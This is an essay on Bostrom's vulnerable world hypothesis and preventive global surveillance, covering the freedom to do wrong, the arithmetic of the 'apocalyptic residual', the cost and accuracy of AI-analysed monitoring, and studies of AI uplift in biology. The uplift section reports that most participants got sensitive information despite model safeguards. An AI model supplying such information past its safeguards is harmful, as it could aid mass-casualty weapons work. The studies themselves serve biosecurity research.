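# Preventive global surveillance against catastrophic acts and the freedom to do wrong

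## What is proposed, and what is the freedom to do wrong?

Preventive global surveillance is a proposed defence against acts of mass killing. Governments would watch every person on Earth closely enough to notice when someone starts to prepare such an act, and officers would stop that person before anyone died. No state has this ability today. The best-known case for building it is in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), where the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked what a civilization could do if a new invention let a few people kill hundreds of millions with ordinary materials. His answer was a very strong form of preventive policing, with monitoring close enough to intercept serious crimes, even by people whom punishment cannot deter. To show how far this might go, he described a "High-tech Panopticon", a world in which everyone wears a camera and microphone and AI analyses the feeds in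 real time. Bostrom argued that the danger is a reason for such surveillance, but he left open whether anyone should build it, all things considered. He said little about the drawbacks because he assumed readers already knew them.

One objection to preventive surveillance, much older than the technology, is that people who cannot do wrong are not free and their good behaviour is not virtue. In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, the philosopher John Harris (2010) raised this objection to the use of drugs, genetic changes or brain interventions to make people behave better. It also applies to preventive surveillance, because the purpose of such surveillance is interception, which means stopping an act after a person has begun to prepare or attempt it but before the harm occurs.

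### How large a harm

Bostrom defines "civilizational devastation" as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, or a fall of more than 50 per cent in world GDP that lasts for more than a decade. In a population of about eight billion, 15 per cent is 1.2 billion deaths. As a share of population, that is more than double the combined toll of the First World War, the Spanish flu and the Second World War. The economic threshold has no precedent either. Bostrom puts the fall in world GDP during the Great Depression at 15 per cent or less, and the world economy mostly recovered within a few years.

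By this standard, even the attacks of 11 September 2001 are "insignificantly small-scale", in Bostrom's words. They killed almost 3,000 people, and it would take some 400,000 attacks of that size to reach the threshold. Bostrom was discussing public debates over surveillance, which often weigh privacy against terrorism on the smaller scale.

Bostrom set the threshold below human extinction because he wanted to know when a harm becomes bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic measures, and he thought that something well short of extinction would do. But the threshold applies to the total harm. In one of his scenarios, hundreds of people who have never met each destroy a city, and only the combined destruction amounts to civilizational devastation. If a government adopted a catastrophe-only limit, a rule that the surveillance system may intercept only attempts at civilizational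 devastation, it would have to decide whether the system may intercept one person with one bomb.

### Interception beside three familiar methods

Societies already reduce crime by teaching people not to want to commit it, by threatening punishment, and by keeping the tools out of reach.

Harris counts moral education, which works on people's motives, among the few tried and tested ways of making people better. Parents teach children to know right from wrong, to avoid causing pain, and to imagine being on the receiving end of their own conduct. Reading and general schooling continue this education. His main example is racism, which he thinks education, public disapproval and legislation have reduced dramatically in the last hundred years. But they have not ended it, and a large reduction that stops short of zero helps much less against mass killing than against prejudice or theft. Bostrom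 uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for the few people who would act to destroy civilization even at great personal sacrifice. He estimates that halving their number might lower the risk from an easily used weapon by only 5 or 10 per cent.

The estimate depends on how destructive such a weapon would be, which nobody knows in advance. If each user could kill a million people, about 1,200 users would have to act before deaths reached 15 per cent of humanity. If each could kill a billion, two would be enough. Bostrom treats every power of ten between a million deaths and the whole human race as roughly equally likely, a range of about 3.9 powers of ten. Halving the number of willing users changes the outcome only if the number needed lies between the old figure and the new one. That band is a factor of two wide, or about 0.3 of a power of ten, so the chance that halving matters is about 0.3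 divided by 3.9, or 8 per cent. The even spread is an assumption, and another would give a different figure, but it is hard to dispute that dissuading half of ten thousand willing users would achieve nothing if two were enough.

Punishment deters a thief who thinks the goods aren't worth the risk of prison. It doesn't deter someone who means to die in a catastrophic attack or would gladly spend a lifetime in prison for it, and Bostrom points out that this remains true even if every perpetrator is certain to be caught. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million is like this, which would mean more than 8,000 people today, with motives ranging from ideological hatred and revenge to delusion and curiosity. He offers no data for the figure, but the argument requires only that the number is not zero, at least for the most destructive weapons. Punishment also comes too late. A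 court can imprison an ordinary murderer before a second killing, but a pathogen that kills a billion people is a catastrophe the first time someone releases it.

Removing the means to cause a catastrophe doesn't depend on changing anyone's motives, and it has helped a great deal with nuclear weapons. Building a bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both of which are hard and expensive to produce. The method fails when the ingredients are widely available, or when industry needs them in too many places for anyone to secure them.

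Interception is meant for the case in which all three have failed, and a person has no scruples, does not fear death or prison, and already has the materials. It requires only that somebody notice the preparations in time and have the power to act. Education and punishment leave people able to commit the crime, while effective interception prevents them from committing it, or at least from finishing it. How much freedom that removes depends on what the freedom to do wrong is.

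### Four senses of the freedom to do wrong

A man who wants to poison a city's water could be free to do so in four senses: he could have permission, be able to choose it, be able to attempt it, or be able to succeed. Each stage of his crime is easy to picture, but the crime is small by Bostrom's standard. Even if he killed everyone in a city of a million, about 0.012 per cent of humanity would die, so a strictly worded catastrophe-only limit would not cover it.

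The poisoner plainly has no permission to commit mass poisoning. The philosophers Julian Savulescu and Ingmar Persson stressed in 2012, in a passage quoted in the review *The Ethical Desirability of Moral Bioenhancement*, that nobody is free to commit serious crime even now, because the law prohibits it on pain of punishment. In *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (2016), they add that people can still break laws, at the risk of punishment, and that taking away this ability is a further step. Many lesser wrongs are legal, such as lying to a friend or humiliating a brother, and few people would want to live under a law that forbade them. Mass poisoning is already forbidden, so anyone who complains that interception takes away the poisoner's freedom must mean something other than permission.

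The poisoner's ability to choose is his ability to weigh the plan, settle on it and intend it. A guard at the reservoir does not affect that ability, but Persson and Savulescu's "God Machine" would. This imaginary computer reads every mind and steps in when someone is about to decide on a grave wrong such as murder, torture or rape. Under it, the poisoner would be about to decide to go ahead and would then change his mind, without noticing the interference.

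Jonathan Pugh (2017), in *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle*, uses Anthony Burgess's novel *A Clockwork Orange* to distinguish choosing an act from carrying it out. The violent Alex undergoes an aversion therapy, the Ludovico technique, which makes him too nauseous to act whenever he begins to form a violent intention. The novel's chaplain describes this as the loss of choice. Pugh thinks the chaplain is mistaken, because Alex still decides on violence and his body stops him. A treatment that took away choice would alter Alex's emotions or motives so that he never decided on violence. Under the Ludovico technique, the poisoner would still decide to go to the reservoir, but nausea would stop him as he set out.

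Pugh distinguishes freedom of choice from freedom of action. Interception calls for a finer division, because it happens between the start of an act and its completion. If the police arrest the man while he is buying the poison, he has chosen the crime and taken a first step towards it, but he never gets near the water. If they wait on the bank and seize his arm as he tips the drum, he has made the attempt and failed. If nobody is watching and he empties the whole drum, but the treatment plant neutralises the poison, he has done everything he set out to do except kill anyone. All three cases leave his power of choice intact and rule out success, but they differ in how much of the attempt he gets to make. Bostrom's wording fits the early arrest best, since he wants states to be able to intercept anybody who "begins preparing" an act of mass destruction. If a weapon takes only minutes to use,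 there may be no later chance to intervene.

The senses are partly connected. Following Aristotle, Pugh argues that people choose among things they believe are in their power. If the poisoner is certain that officers will stop him, he can still wish to kill the city's people, but it is doubtful that he can intend to, just as a sane person cannot intend to jump to the moon. An interception system that was infallible and widely known to be so might therefore limit choice as well as success, without altering anyone's brain. If the system were fallible or secret, he could still choose to poison the city.

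### "Free to fall"

Harris took his name for the freedom to do wrong from John Milton's *Paradise Lost*. In Book III, God sees Satan flying towards the newly made world and tells his Son that humankind will give in to temptation. God says the fault will be man's own, because he made man "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". Harris came to the line through William Golding's novel *Free Fall*, which he read as an undergraduate in the 1960s.

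The speech is a defence against the accusation that a good and all-powerful God would not allow evil. The traditional reply, the free-will defence, is that evildoing follows from a freedom valuable enough to justify it. The philosopher Tom Douglas connects the speech to this defence in his reply to Harris, *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation* (2011).

Milton's Adam does not have permission to eat the fruit, because doing so would break God's one command. He does have the other three freedoms: he can choose to disobey, reach for the fruit and eat it, and nobody stops him. His wrong is a serious one because, in the poem, all his descendants fall with him.

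Harris believes that evolution, not God as Milton thought, gave people their sense of right and wrong. He agrees with Milton that this sense is worthless without the freedom to act against it, and he holds that both autonomy and virtue depend on that freedom. He is less clear about which freedom he means. Pugh shows that Harris sometimes writes about the freedom to do immoral things and sometimes about the freedom to choose them. Harris worries about measures that make wrongdoing impossible. He does not object to laws or moral rules, which make an act wrong and give people reasons to refrain. Education and deterrence clearly leave wrongdoing possible, but interception as reliable as Bostrom wants seems to make it impossible, at least for the acts it covers.

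That result would not trouble Persson and Savulescu, who approve of stopping terror attacks before they happen and describe the God Machine as a particularly effective way of doing so. Unlike the God Machine, though, police who foil a bomb plot leave the plotters' minds as they were.

A supporter of surveillance can offer Harris a compromise in which the system stops attempts at civilizational devastation and leaves people free to commit every lesser wrong. One question is whether this limit would leave the valuable part of the freedom to fall intact. Another is what people who plan no harm would lose by being watched, since catching one person in a million requires watching the other 999,999 as well. In 2006 the astronomer Martin Rees voiced the concern that civilization might be unable to protect itself from a single disastrous individual without sacrificing too much privacy, diversity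 and individualism. Harris shared this concern and added liberty and autonomy to the list.

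## Why might everyone have to be watched?

Bostrom pictures invention as drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People have drawn many balls so far, but no black one. Bostrom attributes this to luck, because he sees little sign that societies choose carefully or wisely what to invent. Nobody can put a ball back, because people cannot un-invent things. If the urn contains a black ball and research continues, somebody will eventually draw it.

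Bostrom's main illustration is an alternative history he calls "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction, and later work showed that a bomb needs material that is very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough. Szilard would have wanted to keep the discovery secret, but he could hardly have persuaded other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why, and each explanation would have spread the secret further. If the US government had closed the physics departments, the dismissed students and professors would have wondered why, and some would have worked out the danger. Scientists abroad would have made the discovery on their own.

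After the first few cities had been destroyed, governments might have tried to confiscate all glass and batteries. In Bostrom's optimistic version, people end up abandoning cities and living without electricity, informers and police watch them constantly, and anyone caught with banned materials is executed on the spot. In the pessimistic version, societies split into factions that fight civil wars with nuclear weapons. The story is fiction, but nobody could have known that real nuclear bombs would be hard to make until physicists had done the work.

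### The hypothesis

The vulnerable world hypothesis generalises from this case. It holds that if technology keeps developing, some set of capabilities will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". He means the present world, which he describes by three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, even where more than 99 per cent of people strongly disapprove of the act. The best-run countries still have murders.
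- The world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People and governments have a wide range of motives. Many act largely from self-interest, and a few belong to the apocalyptic residual.

The case for watching individuals rests on what Bostrom calls a Type-1 vulnerability, a technology so destructive and easy to use that the "apocalyptic residual", the few people who would destroy civilization even at great harm to themselves, makes devastation extremely likely. A more destructive technology can be harder to use and still pose this threat. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small, bulky nuclear device, most cities might well survive. If they could instead make a disease that killed billions in that time, one success would be enough to cause devastation, and Bostrom thinks civilization would probably last only a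 few years.

Other vulnerabilities in his typology call for other remedies, because they don't depend on rare and murderous individuals. If a new weapon gave a decisive advantage to whichever state struck first, the danger would come from governments, which would need a way to enforce agreements with one another. Better surveillance of their own citizens might even make them more formidable in war. In a much worse version of global warming, millions of ordinary people would each do a little damage for private gain, but the damage would build up slowly enough for states to penalise polluters afterwards. A physics experiment might also destroy the planet although everyone involved had judged it safe. Surveillance would find no plot to detect in that case, so the only protection is more caution beforehand.

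### Why the alternatives are partial

Halting all technological development would prevent the invention of a technology that destroys civilization. Bostrom rejects this because it would require ending nearly all inventive work everywhere, and he considers permanent stagnation itself a catastrophe. He is more hopeful about giving up particular lines of research. For example, he would discourage work on enriching uranium with lasers, since slightly cheaper nuclear power is not worth an easier route to the bomb. He would also speed up protective inventions relative to dangerous ones, a policy he calls differential technological development. This gives people more time to prepare, but it is not a lasting solution if protection is much harder to invent than the weapon.

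Secrecy can delay a discovery but cannot stop others from repeating it. Bostrom's examples from real science are not encouraging. When some researchers tried to hold back results on bird flu, the dispute may have drawn more attention to the results than quiet publication would have. He admits that the record is biased, since successfully kept secrets would not appear in it. Controls on materials fail when the materials are as common as glass and batteries, and punishment does not deter people who don't mind being caught.

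That leaves changing people's motives, where the obstacle is partly arithmetical. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would prevent 5 to 10 per cent of catastrophes. Halving reduces the residual by only 0.3 of a power of ten, so his estimate fits an uncertainty of between six powers of ten (0.3/6, or 5 per cent) and three (0.3/3, or 10 per cent) in the number of attackers needed. Even winning over nine in ten of the people in the residual would reduce it by just one power of ten, which would prevent between a sixth and a third of catastrophes.

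The calculation works only if the number of attackers falls within the uncertain range. Bostrom's one person in a million comes to 8,000 people. Civilizational devastation would take 1,200 successful attacks if each killed a million people, 120 if each killed ten million, and 12 if each killed a hundred million. If all 8,000 attacked and succeeded, halving their number would not prevent devastation in any of these cases, because 4,000 attacks would still be more than enough. The estimate of 5 to 10 per cent overstates the benefit of moral education if most of those 8,000 would attack, and is roughly right if only a few hundred would.

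The same arithmetic applies to policing, since stopping nine attackers in ten reduces the number of successful attacks exactly as much as persuading nine in ten not to attack. Bostrom therefore asks for a capacity to prevent highly illegal acts with extremely high reliability, and ends up with nearly universal surveillance. If the authorities knew who belonged to the apocalyptic residual, they could watch those 8,000 people and leave everyone else alone. In a footnote he mentions a milder scheme, in which only people on a long list of "individuals of heightened concern" would wear the monitoring device. But a list can include only people who have given some sign of danger, and if a dozen attackers are enough to cause a catastrophe, it has to include almost every attacker.

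Governments also could not safely wait until the black ball appeared. Bostrom imagines a leading biology laboratory publishing a result, and a blogger explaining a week later how anybody could use it for mass destruction. Governments might have only hours or days of warning, while a reliable surveillance system would take many years to build. On this reasoning, a civilization that needs the system may have to build it before anyone can prove that it is necessary. The other measures would still help against some black balls, and targeted controls on biology and AI might help a great deal. But Bostrom claims that only extremely effective policing, together with global governance, gives general protection, including against inventions nobody has foreseen.

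### Why one country could not opt out

A disease released in one country does not stay there. Bostrom says that, for a weapon of that kind, it would be unacceptable for even one state to go without continuous surveillance or some other almost perfectly effective method of prevention. He thinks a state might refuse because it valued personal freedom too highly or because its constitution protected privacy. Such a state might be admirable in every other way, but he compares it to a "failed state" whose lack of internal control makes it a haven for pirates and terrorists. He thinks other states would have grounds for complaint.

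A rough calculation supports him, if his premises hold. A country with 1 per cent of the world's people has about 80 million inhabitants. If one in a million belonged to the apocalyptic residual, the country would have 80 potential attackers, even before any others moved there to escape surveillance. That is too many to ignore if 12 successful attacks could devastate civilization.

Preventive policing therefore needs some form of global governance that can make reluctant states take part. For the purposes of his hypothesis, Bostrom says, a superpower dominant enough to impose the scheme on everyone else in an emergency would be enough, even without a world government. He adds that concern about black balls does not by itself require the means to be fully legitimate, though people may want legitimacy for other reasons.

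In *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, Tabarrok objects that a global state would itself be one of the likeliest things to devastate civilization. States, not lone individuals, have come closest to Bostrom's threshold. The Mongol conquests, for example, may have killed more than 10 per cent of the world's population. A world state that had to crush all resistance might kill on a similar scale, and it would have reasons to develop the most dangerous weapons to stay in power. This is a strong objection to the remedy, but it does not show that a partial system would work. If this objection and the argument for watching everyone are both right, a vulnerable world has no safe option.

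### How much Bostrom claims

Bostrom treats it as an open question whether the urn contains a black ball, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it does not. He concludes that there is a *pro tanto* reason for stronger surveillance and global governance, meaning a reason that others may outweigh. Its strength is roughly proportional to the probability that the urn contains a black ball. It supports only the power to suppress acts that a very large majority strongly condemns.

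Newspaper readers could easily have thought that Bostrom was calling for mass surveillance. When he presented the argument at the TED conference in Vancouver on 17 April 2019, he told the audience there were "huge downsides and indeed massive risks", Futurism reported. The following week the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell headlined its article on the talk *Mass surveillance could save us from extinction, claims Professor*. Bostrom told Cherwell that his paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance". He said it identified two weaknesses in the present world order and what a general capacity to cope with them would require. The version published in *Global Policy* that November takes the same position.

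### How many people would do it?

Bostrom bases his figure of one person in a million on reasoning rather than a count. He assumes that any randomly chosen person has some small chance of wanting to cause mass destruction, so a population of billions will contain many who do. He also expects the first attack to give other people the idea.

Surveys of attitudes can greatly overstate how many people would kill everyone. *What is malevolence?*, an essay on measuring cruel and selfish traits, cites a study of more than 37,000 people in which over 16 per cent agreed that they would like to make some people suffer, even if they had to suffer too. That is 160,000 times Bostrom's rate, but the statement concerns only some people, and agreeing with it is much less than committing murder. Lists of people who have openly wished to kill all of humanity have the opposite problem, undercounting. Simon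 Knutsson pointed out that one such list omits anyone who kept quiet about having the same wish, or about moral beliefs implying that killing everyone would be right.

The size of the apocalyptic residual must also depend on the weapon. Bostrom includes extortionists and people seeking revenge among those who might set off a glass-and-battery bomb. But an extortionist wants a ransom, and someone who hates one city may have family in another, so neither has much reason to release a disease that would kill people everywhere. Bostrom similarly says that far fewer people would use nuclear weapons than take part in malicious hacking. Fewer people would want to use a more indiscriminate weapon, but fewer would be needed to cause a catastrophe. The astronomer Milan Ćirković claims that surveillance would itself create attackers, so it might also affect the size of the residual.

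People who want to kill billions may also be unable to do it. If one in a hundred of the 8,000 had the necessary skill, patience and opportunity, 80 people would remain. That would be too few to devastate civilization with a weapon that killed ten million people per use, which would take 120 attacks, but more than enough with one that killed a hundred million. The fraction could be much smaller than one in a hundred if the delusions and hatreds that produce such wishes also make people bad at long, careful projects.

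Some dangerous people are competent, however. Both al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to obtain nuclear and biological weapons, and Bostrom thinks they would probably have used them. The FBI attributed the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people, to a scientist at a US Army laboratory. In 2026, CBS News reported in *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons development* that the AI company Anthropic had blocked scientists whose use of its models could have supported such work. None of these cases establishes a wish to kill everyone, but they suggest that people with advanced training sometimes use it to do harm. The easier a weapon is to make, the less competence matters. In Bostrom's most extreme version of easy nukes, anybody could build a thermonuclear bomb at the kitchen sink in an afternoon.

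### Can defence keep up?

Bostrom accepts that a vulnerability can be removed when somebody invents adequate protection. Tabarrok gives this possibility much more weight. A pathogen that would devastate today's world might do little damage in one with cheap and effective vaccines, better protective equipment or genetically improved immune systems. If every technology that could devastate civilization has a possible antidote, the outcome depends on which is invented first. Tabarrok argues that a free society in which many people invent at once is more likely to have the antidote in time.

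If an urn holds only two balls, a weapon and its antidote, drawing both together removes the danger, but in a larger urn drawing several balls at once helps only a little. Suppose that 100 inventions emerge in random order, one a weapon and another its antidote. If they emerge one at a time, the antidote comes first in half of cases. If they emerge ten at a time, the two arrive in the same batch in 1 case in 11, which raises the chance of having the antidote in time from 50 per cent to about 55.

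Tabarrok also argues that faster progress shortens the dangerous period between a weapon and its antidote. Doubling the pace of research would cut a ten-year gap to five. That would help if the weapon took decades to spread, but in Bostrom's disease scenario some group would probably succeed within a few years. An antidote may also have to reach billions of people, while the weapon has to reach only one person willing to use it. Their deepest disagreement is about whether a civilization with every possible technology would be safe. Tabarrok assumes it would, so the danger lies only in the order of discovery. Bostrom thinks that destruction may keep its advantage even then, and that there may never be a protection against nuclear weapons.

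The physicist Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, agrees with Tabarrok that the danger of an invention depends on its surroundings. A germ's ability to start a pandemic depends partly on people's immune systems, and fire does less harm where there are fire-resistant materials and a fire brigade. Whether there are "recipes for ruin", Nielsen's term for simple and cheap instructions for causing a catastrophe, therefore depends on the available defences as well as on physics.

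Tabarrok estimates that there is at most about one black ball for every 500 million white ones, but Nielsen finds humanity's record less reassuring. He imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sands made of magnesium. Its inhabitants have never seen a fire, because carbon dioxide smothers ordinary flames, and they would find the idea absurd. But burning magnesium can take oxygen from carbon dioxide, and once their chemists understood this, anyone could start a fire that spread across the sands. Nielsen has not done the detailed calculations, but his argument does not depend on them. Inventors use what they understand to search for what they want, rather than drawing at random, so a long run of harmless discoveries is weak evidence about what a deliberate search might find.

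Nielsen calls the opposite of Bostrom's view the Friendly World Hypothesis. He doubts that anyone can test either view in the usual way, since both concern every technology people might ever invent. A cheap invention that wiped out humanity would refute the friendly view, but nobody would be alive to use the result.

### Does AI put such weapons within reach?

Bostrom names synthetic biology as a field that might suddenly give individuals the means of mass destruction. Since at least 2023, researchers have been testing whether AI increases this risk by giving untrained people specialist skills. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

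*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps novices do laboratory work, as opposed to answering questions. The study recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked without human help on tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus. About half could use only the internet. The others also had the leading AI models of the time, with certain safety filters switched off. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). This difference could easily be due to chance.

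People with AI tended to get further before they failed, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. A pooled analysis of all the tasks suggested that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range, 0.74 to 2.62, includes both a modest hindrance and a large benefit. Only nine people completed the core tasks, so the trial could not have detected a small effect, but its results make a dramatic effect from those models unlikely.

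AI helps beginners much more with work on a computer. Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested novices on eight sets of problems relevant to biological security, and found that those with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than those with only the internet. Experts with only the internet had attempted four of the sets, and the novices with AI beat them on three. The AI models often did better on their own than the novices did with their help. Almost 90 per cent of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

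One common explanation for the gap between results on screen and in the laboratory is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people gain only from experience. Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reread the participants' conversations from the 2025 trial and found that the models had also often given wrong advice. Models from 2026 advise more accurately, so the trial may understate what a beginner could do now. Jia, Bostock, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, add that the simplest form of biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, and warn against treating inexperience as a defence. However, in tests by the UK AI Security Institute, models answered biology questions better than before but still struggled to complete a full design task. EconoTimes reported these tests alongside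 a warning from the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, in *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026).

None of these results shows that a Type-1 vulnerability exists. They measure skills that a biological attack might require, but a weapon able to kill hundreds of millions would take more than those skills. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more from AI than complete beginners do, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. If so, AI could increase the number of people capable of an attack well before it makes one possible for everyone.

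## How would the High-tech Panopticon work, and how accurate must it be?

Bostrom describes the High-tech Panopticon in a single paragraph and says the details are only illustrative. They are still worth examining because the system could miss a plotter or stop someone harmless at any step from camera to arrest.

### From the tag to the arrest

Everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, a device with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. Bostrom chose the Orwellian name as a reminder of all the ways a government could use the device. Familiar forerunners include ankle tags for offenders, police body cameras, the trackers some parents give their children, and mobile phones. Wearers may take the tag off only where other sensors cover them, which includes most indoor spaces and vehicles.

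The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and audio. Computers classify the wearer's activities, hand movements and nearby objects in real time. People cannot hide messages by encrypting them, because the cameras can see what they type and what appears on their screens. No person sees most of the footage. If the software finds something suspicious, it sends the feed to one of several "patriot monitoring stations", huge offices staffed day and night, where a "freedom officer" watches it on several screens and listens through headphones.

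The officer then chooses a response. The mildest is to ask the wearer, through the tag, for an explanation or a better view. The officer can also send an inspector, a drone or a rapid response unit. Arrest is the last resort, for the small fraction of people who refuse to stop a forbidden activity after repeated warnings. In the world of easy nukes, an officer might ask a man carrying a battery and a pane of glass what they were for. If he was mending a window, he could show the camera the empty frame, and the officer would move on.

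Repeated warnings suit a weapon that takes weeks to build but would be useless against one that takes a minute. Bostrom doesn't say when an officer may skip them. He does say that whether interception is feasible depends on how long the weapon takes to deploy, how visible the preparations are, and whether anyone can tell them apart from behaviour that should remain legal.

The vignette also includes protections for the wearer. Software blurs intimate parts of the body and can hide faces and name tags until they are needed for an investigation. Other software and human supervisors monitor the officers to prevent abuse. These protections may reduce accuracy, because an officer who doesn't know who the wearer is won't know relevant facts about them, such as that they teach chemistry.

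### Variants

In his notes, Bostrom sketches several other versions. Mixed-reality glasses could replace the tag, and they could have enough useful features that people would want them anyway. More radically, the public could do part of the officers' work. The software would remove identifying details from a suspicious feed and send it to 100 random citizens, who would have a duty to watch it and vote on whether it deserved investigation. If at least 10 voted yes, the authorities would receive the original.

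With a threshold of 10 votes in 100, the panel would forward a feed even if the other 90 voters judged it innocent. Suppose that the voters judge independently. If each had a 5 per cent chance of mistaking an innocent scene for a dangerous one, the panel would forward about 3 per cent of innocent feeds. If that chance were 10 per cent, it would forward 55 per cent. The panel would forward 99.8 per cent of real plots even if each voter had only a 20 per cent chance of recognising one.

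If the danger is a weapon that anyone can copy, the voting scheme would teach voters how to build it. Showing 8,000 real plots to 100 people each would reach 800,000 viewers. If one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, about one of those viewers would want to use what they had learned.

The remaining variants apply to people whom the authorities only weakly suspect. A state without universal monitoring might imprison anyone who, according to unreliable indicators, had more than a 1 per cent chance of attempting to destroy a city. A milder policy would only bar such people from the necessary equipment and materials. Bostrom's proposal to tag only listed people falls between the two, since he offers it as a substitute for jail. If the list covered 1 per cent of humanity and included nine in ten of the residual, 80 million people would wear tags and 800 potential attackers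 would remain unwatched.

### What it would cost

Bostrom wrote that a system monitoring everyone in the world would cost less than 1 per cent of world GDP if the price per person fell to about US$140 a year. For the 7.7 billion people alive in 2019, the total would have been $1.08 trillion, or about 1.2 per cent of that year's world GDP of roughly $88 trillion at market exchange rates. The claim is correct only at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries and raises the world GDP figure to more than $130 trillion. That adjustment is reasonable for the wages of officers, whom each country would hire locally, but less so for chips and cloud computing, which cost much the same everywhere.

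The $140 was an example, and current prices for the best-suited AI services are far higher. Google's list price for a live conversation model is $0.002 per minute of video and $0.005 per minute of sound. At that price, analysing one person's feed continuously for a year would cost about $3,700, excluding the model's written replies. For eight billion people that is $29 trillion, or a third of world GDP in 2019. A government buying on that scale would surely pay less than the list price, and it could switch off the analysis while people slept.

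Surveillance costs much less if the software analyses images less often. In *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh estimated the cost of having AI watch all 100 million security cameras in the United States. He assumed one frame every ten seconds, 1,000 tokens per frame (tokens are the units in which AI companies charge for data), and an openly available model costing 10 cents per million tokens. The total is about $30 billion a year, or $315 a camera. This leaves out sound, and the system could miss a good deal between frames. A sensible design would use a cheap model for everything and an expensive one for the moments that looked odd.

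Dwarkesh also expects the price of any given level of AI ability to keep falling tenfold each year. If he is right, the $315 price would drop below $140 in about four months, and the $3,700 price would do so in 17 months. If prices only halved each year, the $3,700 price would take nearly five years, so the cost of the analysis is a temporary obstacle on either assumption.

The tag itself need not be expensive. 404 Media's *Larry Ellison's AI-Powered Surveillance Dystopia Is Already Here* quotes Ellison, the co-founder of the software company Oracle, boasting that the company's body cameras cost $70. If a tag at that price lasted three years, it would add about $23 a year.

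Staff could become the largest expense if the software flags people often. Suppose an officer needs five minutes to review a feed and works 1,800 hours a year. If the software flagged each person once a year on average, the stations would need about 370,000 officers. At one flag a month they would need 4.4 million, and at one a day 135 million.

Bostrom thinks a system costing $140 per person would plausibly pay for itself, because it would nearly eliminate many ordinary crimes and so save money on police, courts and prisons. A system limited to preventing catastrophes would not produce that saving, because its officers would have to ignore crimes such as burglary. Taxpayers would have to fund the whole system as insurance against a disaster that might never happen.

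### What the software can recognise

In 2019 Bostrom thought that a state making full use of existing technology could already protect itself against a considerable share of Type-1 vulnerabilities. Video analysis has improved a great deal since then. Older software could detect only a narrow range of objects that its makers had laboriously trained it to recognise, and the ACLU, an American civil liberties organisation, says it often performed poorly. With large language models, video analysis is no longer limited to a fixed list of objects.

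According to The Irish Times' *AI spying tools unnerve Putin as surveillance risks mount* (2026), intelligence officers can now search huge amounts of video by describing behaviour in ordinary words. They can look for two men handing over a bag, a person who has changed clothes several times in a day, or a recently repainted car. A co-founder of Airis, which sells such a system, said that work that used to take days now takes minutes. In *The Realities of AI Video Surveillance*, the security expert Schneier (2026) also identifies AI's ability to answer natural-language questions about footage as the new development.

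In the most dramatic use so far, Israeli intelligence took footage from Tehran's traffic cameras and used AI to find patterns in the movements of senior officials' bodyguards. This helped establish the time and place of a meeting on 28 February 2026, at which an attack killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. According to the Irish Times, Israel combined the video with other intelligence, including reports from human sources.

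Unlike Israel, which knew whom it was looking for, the High-tech Panopticon would have to notice a stranger whom nobody suspected, doing something nobody had asked about. Some Chinese systems have moved in this direction. The Decoder's *China turns its aging camera network into an AI-powered mass surveillance apparatus* describes cameras that automatically raise an alarm when they detect erratic driving, a gathering crowd or suicidal behaviour on a bridge. A passer-by would recognise all of these, whereas the early stages of a biological attack might look like ordinary laboratory work.

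A determined person can also hide from good software. During the war in Gaza, Israel and its allies used vast resources to look for the Hamas leader Yahya Sinwar, and even searched crowds for his long stride. Soldiers killed him in October 2024 in what the military called a chance encounter. A drone filmed him in his last moments but did not recognise him, because he was wearing goggles and had wound a scarf around his ears. Universal tags would have made it harder for him to hide, since a person without one would stand out and everyone nearby would be carrying cameras. But Israel would first have needed enough control over the territory to make people wear them, and it did not have that in Gaza's tunnels.

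The Panopticon's network could be its weak point. After the attack in Tehran, Russia's security services shut down parts of the surveillance system that protects Vladimir Putin, and engineers checked the system for connections to the internet. An official from a country in Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of English-speaking states, told reporters that "there is always a way in". A plotter who broke into the Panopticon might learn which places it covered badly, or replace his own feed with a recording of himself asleep.

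Better cameras and cheaper analysis have brought the technology close to what the vignette describes. Employees of OpenAI and Google said in a court brief, quoted in *I want the deal that the US government got*, that the devices and data streams needed to monitor a whole population in real time already exist. But nobody has measured how often such a system would detect preparations for mass killing, and nobody could measure this for a weapon that hasn't been invented yet. The detection rate the system would need is much easier to work out.

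### How many plotters could it miss?

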